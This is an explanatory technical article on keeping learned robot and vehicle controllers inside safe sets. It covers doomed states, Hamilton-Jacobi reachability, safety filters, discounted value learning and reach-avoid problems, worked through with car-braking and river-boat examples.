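# Self-Predictive World Models and Reach-Avoid Control for Keeping Learned Controllers in Safe Sets

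## What does it mean for a controller to stay inside a safe set?

A controller is a program that chooses, many times a second, what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or how fast a robot arm lifts a bag. Engineers used to write these programs by hand from the equations of motion. Many now train them on data, and a trained controller may work well for months and then do something disastrous in a situation its training data did not cover. One remedy is to keep the trained controller unchanged and add a second program. Engineers work out beforehand which situations still allow the machine to avoid an accident, and the second program overrides any action that would take the machine out of those situations. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, does this when engineers can write down the machine's equations of motion. World models, which are learned simulators, extend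 the method to machines that rely on cameras and to accidents that nobody can describe with equations.

### The controlled system

The *state* of a system is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what the system will do next, given the actions it receives. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. Distance alone is not enough, because a slow car and a fast car can both be 8 metres away. The *action* is what the controller can set at each moment, within the limits of the hardware. For the car, it is the braking or acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, adds a third input, the disturbance, to cover wind, worn motors and errors in the model. The rule is then x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u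 the action, w the disturbance and x′ the next state.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A learned policy is usually a neural network trained, for instance, on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in a simulator. The network outputs an action even in states unlike any in its training data, and training alone does not guarantee that its actions are harmless.

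### Failed, doomed and safe

The designer first names the states that count as failure, such as a collision or a spill. These make up the *failure set*, and all other states form the *constraint set*. A state in the constraint set can still be unsafe, because the system may be unable to avoid failure from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from the leader satisfies the constraint, but may be flying too fast to avoid a collision by turning, climbing or descending.

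The car and the wall make the point in numbers. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Its speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so it needs two seconds to stop. Its average speed over those two seconds is 5 m/s, and it therefore covers 10 metres. In general, a car with speed v and maximum braking a stops after a time v/a, at an average speed of v/2, over a distance

d = v²/(2a).

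Now suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 10 metres to stop. Under full braking it reaches the wall at √(v² − 2ad) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s, and any weaker braking makes the impact harder. The car is in a *doomed state*, which is a state that is not yet a failure but from which every sequence of actions leads to one.

The stopping distance, v²/(2a), is therefore also the boundary between safe and unsafe states. States with d below zero are failures, because the car has gone into the wall. States with d between zero and v²/(2a) are doomed, because no choice of actions can prevent failure. States with d at or above v²/(2a) make up the *safe set*, the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. A car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall counts as safe under this convention.

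The doomed region grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s the same car needs 40 metres to stop, and at 30 m/s it needs 90. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, derives the same curve for a braking rate of one, v²/2, and adds cases that a car on a line can't illustrate. A robot that moves in a plane can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction of travel matters as well as its speed. A small aeroplane that flies into a winding cave may be doomed from the entrance onwards, in which case it is already doomed once it can no longer avoid entering. A system without momentum has no doomed states of this sort.

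Doomed states have several names. Roboticists call them inevitable collision states, a concept that *Inevitable collision states* also applies to moving obstacles. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) groups failed and doomed states together as the losing set, a term that fits the view of safety as a game against the surroundings.

A monitor that checks only for present failure can't protect the car, because it raises the alarm only on impact. Looking one step ahead barely helps. Suppose the controller updates ten times a second and the monitor refuses any action that would put the car into the wall by the next update. At 10 m/s the car covers one metre between updates, so the monitor first intervenes about a metre from the wall, and even under full braking from there the car hits the wall at roughly 9.5 m/s. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*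 acknowledges the same weakness in its own method, which repairs actions to keep the next state out of a list of known bad states. That list may at first contain only the failures themselves. As long as it omits some states from which failure is unavoidable, an action can pass the check and still lead to a violation several steps later.

### Controlled invariance

The monitor needs a set of states from which the system can be kept safe indefinitely, so that it only has to check whether the current state is in the set. A set is *controlled invariant* if from every state in it some action keeps the system in it. If the set also contains no failures, safety follows by induction, because some action keeps the system in the set for the next step, and the same holds at every step after that. With disturbances, the action has to keep the system in the set for every disturbance within the stated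 bounds.

To prove the property for the car, let s = d − v²/(2a), the room left over if the car brakes fully from now on. Under full braking, d and v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so s stays constant. Any gentler action makes s fall while the car is moving forward, so no action can raise it. A car with s at or above zero can therefore keep it there by braking fully, which makes the set controlled invariant. For a car with s = −2, as in the example, v²/(2a) exceeds d by at least 2 metres until it crashes, so its speed cannot drop below √20 m/s and it hits the wall within two seconds. No larger set would work, because a car that starts with negative s always crashes. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives the general result that every trajectory starting outside the safe set fails in finite time.

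The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built a theory around such sets to study economies and evolving species, whose future nobody can predict and in which no single decision maker optimises an objective. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) proposed a less demanding approach, which keeps only the trajectories that obey the given constraints at every instant and works out which controls permit them. In his account, a system can continue with the control it inherited from the past while it is inside the permitted region. If it reaches the boundary with its velocity pointing outward, it must find another control or enlarge the region to remain viable.

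Waiting until the boundary to act works if the region is itself controlled invariant. The moving car's constraint set is not, so a driver who waits until its boundary to brake will hit the wall. Viability theory therefore focuses on the largest controlled-invariant part of the constraint set, called the *viability kernel*, which is the same as the safe set. Aubin's *Viability Theory* (1991) is the field's standard monograph. The idea of controlled invariance is older, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* traces it to work by Bertsekas in 1972.

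Control theorists still use Aubin's inward and outward velocities to test whether a set is controlled invariant. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state the test as a version of Nagumo's theorem, in which a closed set is controlled invariant exactly when, at each point of its boundary, some available action makes the system move along the boundary or into the set. When the car is on the boundary curve d = v²/(2a), full braking moves the state along the curve until the car stops at the wall.

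Many authors call any controlled-invariant set without failures "a safe set", and small ones are easy to find. Hsu and colleagues give the examples of a robot at rest among stationary objects, which avoids collisions by never moving, and early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe merge onto the highway. It is harder to find a set large enough for the machine to do its work, which is why researchers are interested in the largest one. Computing that set for systems more complex than a car on a line is a separate topic.

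### The parts of a safety filter

A *safety filter* uses a safe set while the machine runs. Hsu and colleagues divide it into three components. A *monitor* checks each action the controller proposes. A *fallback policy* is a controller whose only purpose is to avoid failure. A *rule of intervention* determines what the machine does when the monitor rejects an action.

One such filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has flown since 2014 on F-16 fighters, where the controller it overrides is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin,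 the manufacturer, credits the system on its *Auto GCAS* page with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents.

The filter's monitor must check the state after the proposed action. If the controller proposes to hold 10 m/s for another tenth of a second, the car will travel another metre without slowing, so the monitor must reject the action if less than 11 metres remain. The check must also use the filter's actual fallback policy. A fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop the car, so a filter built on it protects a smaller set and interrupts the controller far more often.

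Hsu and colleagues prove that these components suffice. If the monitor accepts the fallback policy's action in the starting state, the filtered machine never fails, whatever the task controller proposes. This is because each accepted action leaves the machine in a state from which the fallback policy can still avoid failure, so a harmless action is again available at the next cycle. The fallback policy may never run. In one of their examples, a robot moves through an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The filter allows only actions after which the robot can still stop within the space its sensors have found free, so the robot cannot hit a wall it has not yet seen.

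The proof does not depend on how the task controller works, which makes the approach attractive for learned policies. Hobbs and colleagues note that verification gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace the controller. However, they do not think the filter justifies flying a bad controller.

Safety filters differ in how abruptly they intervene. The simplest switch to the fallback policy at the edge of the safe set, which leaves the controller the most freedom but can make the machine jerk back and forth when the controller keeps pushing at the edge. Wang and colleagues contrast these with filters that solve a small optimisation problem every cycle to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. A filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) instead blends braking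 into the policy's command at a fixed ratio once the stopping margin, the same leftover room as the car's s, falls below a threshold.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the state, the dynamics and the failure set. That isn't possible for a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets and watches it through a camera, because the observation is an array of pixels and no usable equation predicts when the sweets will fall out. A *world model* addresses this with an encoder, which compresses observations into a short vector, and a predictor, which computes how that vector changes under each action. Both are trained on recorded data. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model for this task. The task also has doomed states, because after a hard enough pull on the bottom of the bag, the sweets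 will spill whatever the arm does next, even though the camera does not yet show a spill.

### Three kinds of claim

The statement that a controller is safe can mean quite different things, depending on the evidence for it.

The claim that a controller stays inside a safe set may rest on a proof that covers every case under a stated model. The argument about the car is a proof of this kind, and it assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves the braking, a car moving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from the wall, is still safe according to the proof but hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues write that for aircraft, too, guarantees derived from a model are void when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can widen the model by proving the claim for every disturbance within some bound, but the proof then assumes that no disturbance exceeds that bound. This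 assumption is harder to judge for a learned model, because its errors have no obvious bound. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution to their safety problem would give an assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the failure classifier.

Other claims put a bound on a probability, for example that the machine avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ. Here failures may occur even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a bound over the entire future from a bound over a limited horizon or at each time step. This distinction matters because a failure probability of 0.1 per cent per step gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over a thousand independent steps, which is 100 seconds at ten steps a second. Such bounds also need a statistical assumption, commonly that conditions in use follow the same distribution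 as those in training. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner and much less so for a car, where the dangerous events are often the rare ones that a probability estimate misses.

The remaining claims rest on failure rates measured in trials. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks safety requirements as hard, probabilistic and soft. A soft constraint is one that the method encourages but does not guarantee, so measurement is usually the only evidence of how well it is met. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter cut failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained by imitation, which leaves more than a third of the failures. Measurement requires no model of the machine, but the results apply only to conditions like those of the trials, and they cannot establish very low failure rates. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 per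 cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, at the same confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

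## How is the safe set computed when the dynamics are known?

For a car driving straight at a wall, the stopping-distance formula gives the safe set. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute the set numerically. The standard method is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which assigns every state a number that is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. The method needs only the equations of motion and a description of failure.

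### Scoring a trajectory by its worst moment

A state is either safe or unsafe, but a graded measure is easier to compute with. Hsu and colleagues trace the use of such a measure to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Instead of asking whether a pursuer catches an evader, Isaacs asked how close the pursuer gets. The pursuer catches the evader if the closest distance falls below a set radius, and the best strategies for the graded game are also best for the original one.

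In safety analysis the graded quantity is the *margin function* ℓ, which is negative exactly on the failure set. A common choice is the distance to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. One failure is enough to ruin a trajectory, so its score is the smallest margin along the way. The *value function* V(x) is the best score that any policy can achieve from the state x:

V(x) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(xₜ).

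If V(x) is zero or more, some policy keeps the machine out of the failure set forever. If V(x) is negative, every policy fails sooner or later. For the car, take ℓ to be the distance d to the wall. The best policy is full braking, so V equals the leftover room s = d − v²/(2a). (For doomed states, one has to imagine that the car rolls on through the wall.)

The definition refers to infinitely many future steps. To get rid of them, separate the present from the rest. The smallest margin over the whole trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The action u cannot change the margin now. It does determine the next state f(x,u), from which the best achievable score is V(f(x,u)). Hence

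V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}.

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters that work across different robot bodies, uses it in the same form.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, so good moments can compensate for a fatal one. Suppose one drive has margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1, and another has margins of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The sums are 14 and 4, so maximising the sum favours the drive that ends in a crash. A large penalty for crashing would reverse the preference, but the result would then depend on the size of the penalty, and no particular total would separate safe states from those where a crash is unavoidable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch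 as the reason why reachability and reinforcement learning do not fit together directly.

The equation also supplies the monitor and fallback policy of a safety filter. If V(x) ≥ 0, both terms inside the minimum are at least zero, so x is not a failure state and at least one action leads to a state with V ≥ 0. The set of states with V ≥ 0 is therefore controlled invariant. The monitor accepts an action u if V(f(x,u)) ≥ 0, and the fallback policy chooses the action that maximizes V(f(x,u)).

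### Value iteration on a river

*Value iteration* solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with V = ℓ, puts this into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new V, and repeats until V stops changing.

As an example, a boat is on a river with six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and a waterfall at cell 0. In cells 1 and 2 the current carries the boat one cell downstream per step, whatever the engine does. In cells 3 to 5 the boat can use its engine to stay in place or drift one cell downstream. It can also move upstream from cell 4 to cell 5, but in cell 3 the current is too strong for that. The margin is the cell number, except at the waterfall, where it is −1.

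| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: V = ℓ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After sweep 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After sweep 2 (final) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Final values with gusts | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

In the first sweep, cell 1 leads only to the waterfall, so its new value is min{1, −1} = −1. Cell 2 leads only to cell 1, which still had its starting value of 1, so cell 2 gets min{2, 1} = 1. The boat can stay in cell 3 or drift to cell 2, so cell 3 keeps its value of min{3, max{3, 2}} = 3. In the second sweep, cell 2 gets min{2, −1} = −1. A third sweep changes nothing. The safe set is cells 3, 4 and 5, and the boat cannot avoid the waterfall from cells 1 or 2. If the task controller proposes drifting from cell 3, the monitor rejects the action because V = −1 at cell 2, and the fallback policy holds the boat in place.

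Each sweep spreads information about the waterfall by one cell. After n sweeps, V is the best achievable worst margin over only the next n steps, so the values start too high and come down with further sweeps. Stopping early gives a safe set that is too large. After one sweep, for example, the set still wrongly includes cell 2.

The solution also depends on the starting point. A function equal to −1 in every cell satisfies the equation, because min{ℓ(x), −1} is −1 everywhere, but it wrongly labels every cell in the river unsafe. Value iteration avoids this solution by starting from ℓ and descending to the largest solution, which is the correct one. A neural network with random initial weights does not start from ℓ, so it may converge to a wrong solution.

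### Disturbances as an opponent

Reachability analysis treats the disturbance w as an opponent who picks the most harmful value within the stated bounds:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x,u,w))}.

The order of the max and the min favours the opponent, who picks w after seeing u. Suppose a gust can push the boat one extra cell downstream in any step. Holding position in cell 3 is no longer safe, because a gust would move the boat to cell 2. In cell 4 the engine can push upstream, so the boat stays in cell 4 or above even with a gust. The safe set therefore shrinks to cells 4 and 5. The value of cell 5 falls from 5 to 4, because one gust can push the boat down to cell 4.

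In continuous time, with f now standing for the velocity of the state, the recursion becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs* equation,

min{ℓ(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(x,u,w)} = 0,

with V = ℓ at the final time. At each state one of the two terms is zero. Either the worst moment is now, so V equals ℓ, or V stays constant while both sides play their best, as s does when the car brakes fully. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out what the opponent may know in continuous time: it can respond to the control so far, but it cannot foresee later control. V often has kinks, where its gradient does not exist, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution.

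The resulting guarantee is strong. A machine with this filter never enters the failure set, whatever the task controller proposes and whatever the disturbance does. It holds under these conditions:

- The machine starts in a state with V ≥ 0.
- The equations of motion are right, and every error in them amounts to a disturbance within the stated bounds at every step.
- The filter knows the exact state. With partial information, engineers have to compute the safe set over everything the machine might know instead.
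- The margin function is negative on every state that ought to count as a failure.
- The computed V satisfies the equation wherever the machine can go, including between the points of the grid on which a computer stores it.
- The filter checks every action, and the machine carries out the fallback action in full and on time.
- No failure occurs between two time steps, because the discrete equation covers only the steps themselves.

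The second condition is hard to confirm in advance, so *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) uses a filter that also intervenes during operation when new observations lower confidence in the computed guarantee. In the experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. It also retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced in flight.

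### Switching, barriers and rollouts

One kind of filter switches to the fallback policy only when the next action would make V negative. This gives the task controller the most freedom, but the filter intervenes abruptly. For a car moving at 10 m/s, 20 metres from the wall, s = 10. With ten updates a second, the filter lets the car hold its speed for a full second, then applies full braking.

A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h that is zero or more on some safe set and may fall only at a limited rate. In discrete time the condition on each action is

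h(f(x,u)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1.

After n steps, h is at least (1 − α)ⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. Setting α = 1 gives the switching test again. With h = s and α = 0.05, the car in the example may lose at most half a metre of leftover room in the next tenth of a second. At constant speed it would lose a full metre, so it must start braking immediately, at about half its maximum. As s shrinks, the required braking approaches the maximum.

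When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest permitted action becomes a quadratic optimisation. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a related filter for a robot hand, where a parameter β between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the filter overrides the task policy near the boundary.

Finding a valid h is difficult because, at every state in the set, some action within the machine's limits must satisfy the condition. The distance d does not meet this requirement. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, with α = 0.05, the condition allows the car to lose 0.4 metres of distance in the next tenth of a second, but even under full braking it loses 0.975 metres. Hsu and colleagues note that existing methods for constructing barrier functions work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly. They also note that V, where it is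 smooth, is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. An engineer who can compute V can therefore make the intervention gradual without giving up any safe states.

*Model predictive shielding* checks each action by simulation, so it needs neither V nor h. At each cycle it simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action if the simulated machine never fails and finishes in a small set of states where the fallback policy is known to keep it safe, such as the states at rest. If the check fails, the machine uses the fallback policy, which passed the same check one cycle earlier. With disturbances, the filter must simulate the whole set of states the machine might reach instead of a single trajectory, and that set must avoid every failure and end up entirely inside the known safe set.

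Such a rollout proves safety for only one rescue plan, so the filter rejects actions after which only a different plan would have worked. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured how much this can interfere with a task. In one simulation, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback policy drives into a side pocket and waits there. With model predictive shielding, the robot followed its task controller on 55.3 per cent of steps, kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With a barrier function built from the same fallback policy, it followed the task controller on only 28.8 per cent of steps.

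A third filter, gatekeeper, reached the goal and used the task controller on 87.5 per cent of steps. It simulates running the task controller for up to ten seconds before switching to the fallback policy, and searches for the latest switching time that still works. It can therefore allow a quick move to the goal that would seem unsafe if the robot had to turn back after a tenth of a second. These results are averages over only five trials, and gatekeeper also needs a forecast of the obstacle that stays accurate for longer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods depend on the accuracy of the model and the quality of the fallback policy.

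### The cost of a grid

To solve the safety Bellman equation for a continuous system, a computer divides the state space into a grid and stores one value per cell. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two state variables need 10⁴ cells. Four variables need 10⁸, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Six need 10¹², which at four bytes per value takes four terabytes for one copy of V, and the computer has to try many actions and disturbances in each cell on every sweep. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables.

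Many machines exceed this limit. *ConDR* (2026), a paper on learned value functions, includes a quadrotor with 13 state variables, for which the same grid would have 10²⁶ cells. Splitting a system into smaller parts or using special hardware can raise the limit. The alternative is to replace the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of V. The network trains on states the system visits, and each update moves its output at one state closer to the right-hand side of the equation at that state.

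### Discounting, and the direction of its error

The safety Bellman equation is poorly suited to such training. Two constant guesses of −1 and −2 for the river both come out of a sweep unchanged, still one apart, so repeated updates need not bring different guesses together. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

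V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}.

Taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Each sweep therefore reduces the gap by at least the factor γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and the false solution for the river disappears. At γ = 0.9, a guess of −1 everywhere gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 at cell 5 after one sweep, and the values keep rising in later sweeps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true V.

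For any γ below 1, the discounted solution differs from the true V but is never below it. Let B be the minimum on the right-hand side, which is at most ℓ because ℓ is one of its terms. The discounted right-hand side is a weighted average of ℓ and B, so it is at least B. When the input is the true V, B equals V, so the result is at least V. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so further sweeps stay at or above V, and so does the discounted solution they converge to. The discount can therefore make a state look safer than it is, but never less safe. Failure states keep negative values, because ℓ is negative there and neither term in the average exceeds it, so the only misjudged states are doomed ones.

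The error can be large. Suppose that failure is unavoidable in k steps at the latest, and that the margin is +1 before it and −1 at it. Write Vₖ for the discounted value k steps before failure. Then V₀ = −1, and each step back gives

Vₖ = (1 − γ) + γVₖ₋₁, so that 1 − Vₖ = γ(1 − Vₖ₋₁), and therefore Vₖ = 1 − 2γᵏ.

At γ = 0.9, V₆ is −0.06 and V₇ is +0.04. A filter that uses these values therefore classifies a state as safe even if failure in seven steps is unavoidable. The value turns negative only six steps before the failure, when it is too late to prevent it. The car travelling at 10 m/s, 8 metres from the wall, hits it at the twelfth update even under full braking. With this margin function, the value of the car's state is 1 − 2 × 0.9¹², or about 0.44.

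With a higher γ, only states further from failure are misjudged. At γ = 0.99, these are the states that will inevitably fail in 69 or more steps, and at 0.999, in 693 or more. With a graded margin such as distance, the size of the error depends on how large the margins before the failure are compared with the depth of the failure, but the error still makes states look safer than they are.

The published proofs agree with this derivation. Chen and colleagues write the discounted equation with the signs reversed, so positive values mean danger. Their own approximation uses a different technique from Fisac's discount, and they prove by the same monotonicity argument that it never overstates the danger. El-Hajj and colleagues note that an earlier discounted formulation, by Akametalu and others, also does not exactly recover the original reachability problem.

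El-Hajj and colleagues also offer a discount that preserves the sign of the margin. It multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ, which is always positive, so a future failure still counts as negative. For avoiding failure, the equation becomes V(x) = min{ℓ(x), γ max over u of V(f(x,u))}. They prove the result for reaching a target and state that the case of avoiding failure is analogous. A state doomed to fail in seven steps now has the value −0.9⁷, or about −0.48. Over an infinite horizon, however, the discounted margins of a safe trajectory shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero. A state doomed to fail far in the future has a value just below zero, so a network with small errors cannot reliably distinguish it from a safe state.

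### What a neural approximation loses

A learned value function has sources of error beyond the discount. Chen and colleagues measured them on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in three tasks: walking on flat ground, walking on rough ground and avoiding moving obstacles. They learned the value of a fixed walking policy with Fisac's discounted equation, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The learned function rated as safe between 49 and 60 per cent of the states that led to a failure. Its warnings covered only about 22 per cent of the time between the start of an episode and the failure.

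The paper attributes this to the slow spread of information, the same effect that leaves cell 2 looking safe after one sweep of the river. The discount is not the main cause, because a version without it that also looked only one step ahead did about as badly. The paper's method takes the worst margin over a random stretch of a recorded trajectory, averaging about 100 steps, before using the network's estimate. It missed between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent of the unsafe states in simulation. On the physical robot, it missed 20 per cent in the balance task and 31 per cent in the obstacle task, compared with 45 and 72 per cent for the discounted baseline.

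Handling disturbances requires a second learner. In ISAACS, a method that Hsu and colleagues describe, a safety policy trains against a disturbance policy that learns to make it fail. A four-legged robot that uses such a safety policy as its filter stays on its feet when a person kicks it. V is too low if the safety policy is suboptimal, which restricts the machine more than necessary, and too high if the disturbance policy misses the worst disturbance, which makes the machine less safe.

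A simulated aircraft test in *ConDR* suggests how much the opponent affects the collision rate. Two of the systems have three and six state variables, few enough for the researchers to verify that every run began in a safe state. With no filter, the aircraft flew straight. In the three-variable system, it collided in 17.8 per cent of runs against an opponent that turned towards it as fast as possible, and in 21.5 per cent against a learned opponent. In the six-variable system, the figures were 14 and 16 per cent. The researchers had no ground truth for the larger systems, with 9 and 13 variables, so they could not verify the starting states.

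Training two opposed networks can also fail to converge. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its version of adversarial training converges, but only from a starting point close enough to a solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that such methods need many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier as they learn new things. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), which applies adversarial training to the latent states of a world model, tries to counter optimistic value estimates by training two value networks and using the lower of their outputs.

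None of this restores the guarantee. The proof requires every state with V ≥ 0 to have an action that leads to another such state, whatever the disturbance. An exact solution of the equation has this property everywhere, but training only pushes a network towards it at sampled states. Even if a network is known to be within ε of the true V everywhere, its fallback policy may choose an action whose true value is up to 2ε below the best action's, and this loss can recur at every step. Hsu and colleagues state that safety filters with neural value functions "come with no guarantees".

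A rollout check can recover the guarantee because it does not rely on the learned value. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" under a supervisor that applies such a scheme. ISAACS also uses its learned safety policy as the fallback in a rollout. Before each action, the filter computes every state the machine could reach under the permitted disturbances and requires all of them to end in a known safe set. A poor network then causes unnecessary interventions instead of accidents, provided the machine starts in a state that passes the check. The guarantee still depends on the equations of motion and the disturbance bounds, and the computed set must include every state the machine could reach. The computation usually overestimates this set, which makes the filter more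 cautious.

Other researchers try to repair the value function itself. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states where the learned function wrongly allows the system to leave the supposed safe set, and train on those counterexamples. Their filter had no constraint violations in a physics simulation or in races with a real autonomous car. This is a measured failure rate, and proving safety would require verifying the network over every state the car can reach.

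## What does reach-avoid reasoning add to avoiding failure?

A robot that never moves may be safe, but most machines have a task, such as delivering a parcel or landing on a runway. A *reach-avoid problem* therefore requires the machine to reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. Computer scientists call the requirement to reach the target *liveness*. This requirement also helps with safety, because engineers can verify in a finite number of steps that a plan ends somewhere the machine can safely stay.

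### The reach-avoid equation

A function g describes the target set and is zero or more exactly there. Suppose a machine is at the target at step τ. The arrival counts only if no failure came before it, so its score is the smaller of g(x_τ) and the worst margin ℓ up to that step. One good arrival is enough, so the score of the whole trajectory is the best score over all τ:

V(x) = max over policies of max over τ ≥ 0 of min{g(x_τ), min over t ≤ τ of ℓ(xₜ)}.

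The states with V ≥ 0 make up the *reach-avoid set*.

As with avoidance, the definition reduces to a single step. In state x, the machine can treat the present moment as its arrival, which scores min{ℓ(x), g(x)}. Or it can go on, which scores min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}. V is the larger of these two numbers. The present margin ℓ(x) limits both, so it can stand outside:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max{g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}}.

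The innermost maximum selects the best action, and the maximum around it takes the better of reaching the target now and continuing. The minimum caps the value at the current margin, so later success can't make up for a failure now. With disturbances, "max over u" becomes "max over u of min over w", as before.

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu and colleagues write l for what is −g here and g for what is −ℓ here, and a value of zero or less means success. The minimums and maximums in their equation are therefore swapped here. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* also uses values of zero or less for success.

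The example of the boat on the river shows how the reach-avoid set differs from the safe set. We consider two targets, a jetty in cell 5 and a buoy in cell 2. In each case, g is 1 in the target cell and −1 everywhere else.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for avoiding the waterfall | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| V for reaching the jetty in cell 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
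| V for reaching the buoy in cell 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 is safe, but the current there is too strong for the boat to reach the jetty. A boat in cell 2 can't avoid going over the waterfall, but the cell is still in the buoy's reach-avoid set because the boat reaches the buoy first. Intersecting the safe set with the states that can reach the target isn't enough either, because the actions needed for each may conflict, as Hsu and colleagues point out. If the target were a pool below the waterfall, a boat in cell 4 could reach it or stay safe, but not both.

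Value iteration for this problem starts from min{ℓ, g}, so at first only a boat already at the target counts as succeeding. Each sweep allows one more step of travel, so the values rise. After one sweep, the buoy's set contains only cells 2 and 3. Stopping early therefore makes the set too small, whereas for avoidance it makes the set too large.

The starting point of value iteration matters here too. In cell 3, with the jetty as the target, the boat can hold its position forever, so the equation reduces to V(3) = min{3, max{−1, V(3)}}. Any number from −1 to 3 satisfies it. The correct value is the lowest, −1. Value iteration finds the highest if it starts from ℓ, but that value solves a different problem, in which the boat succeeds by either reaching the jetty or staying clear of the waterfall forever. If there is no target, g is −∞ and the equation becomes the safety Bellman equation, whose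 correct solution is the highest one.

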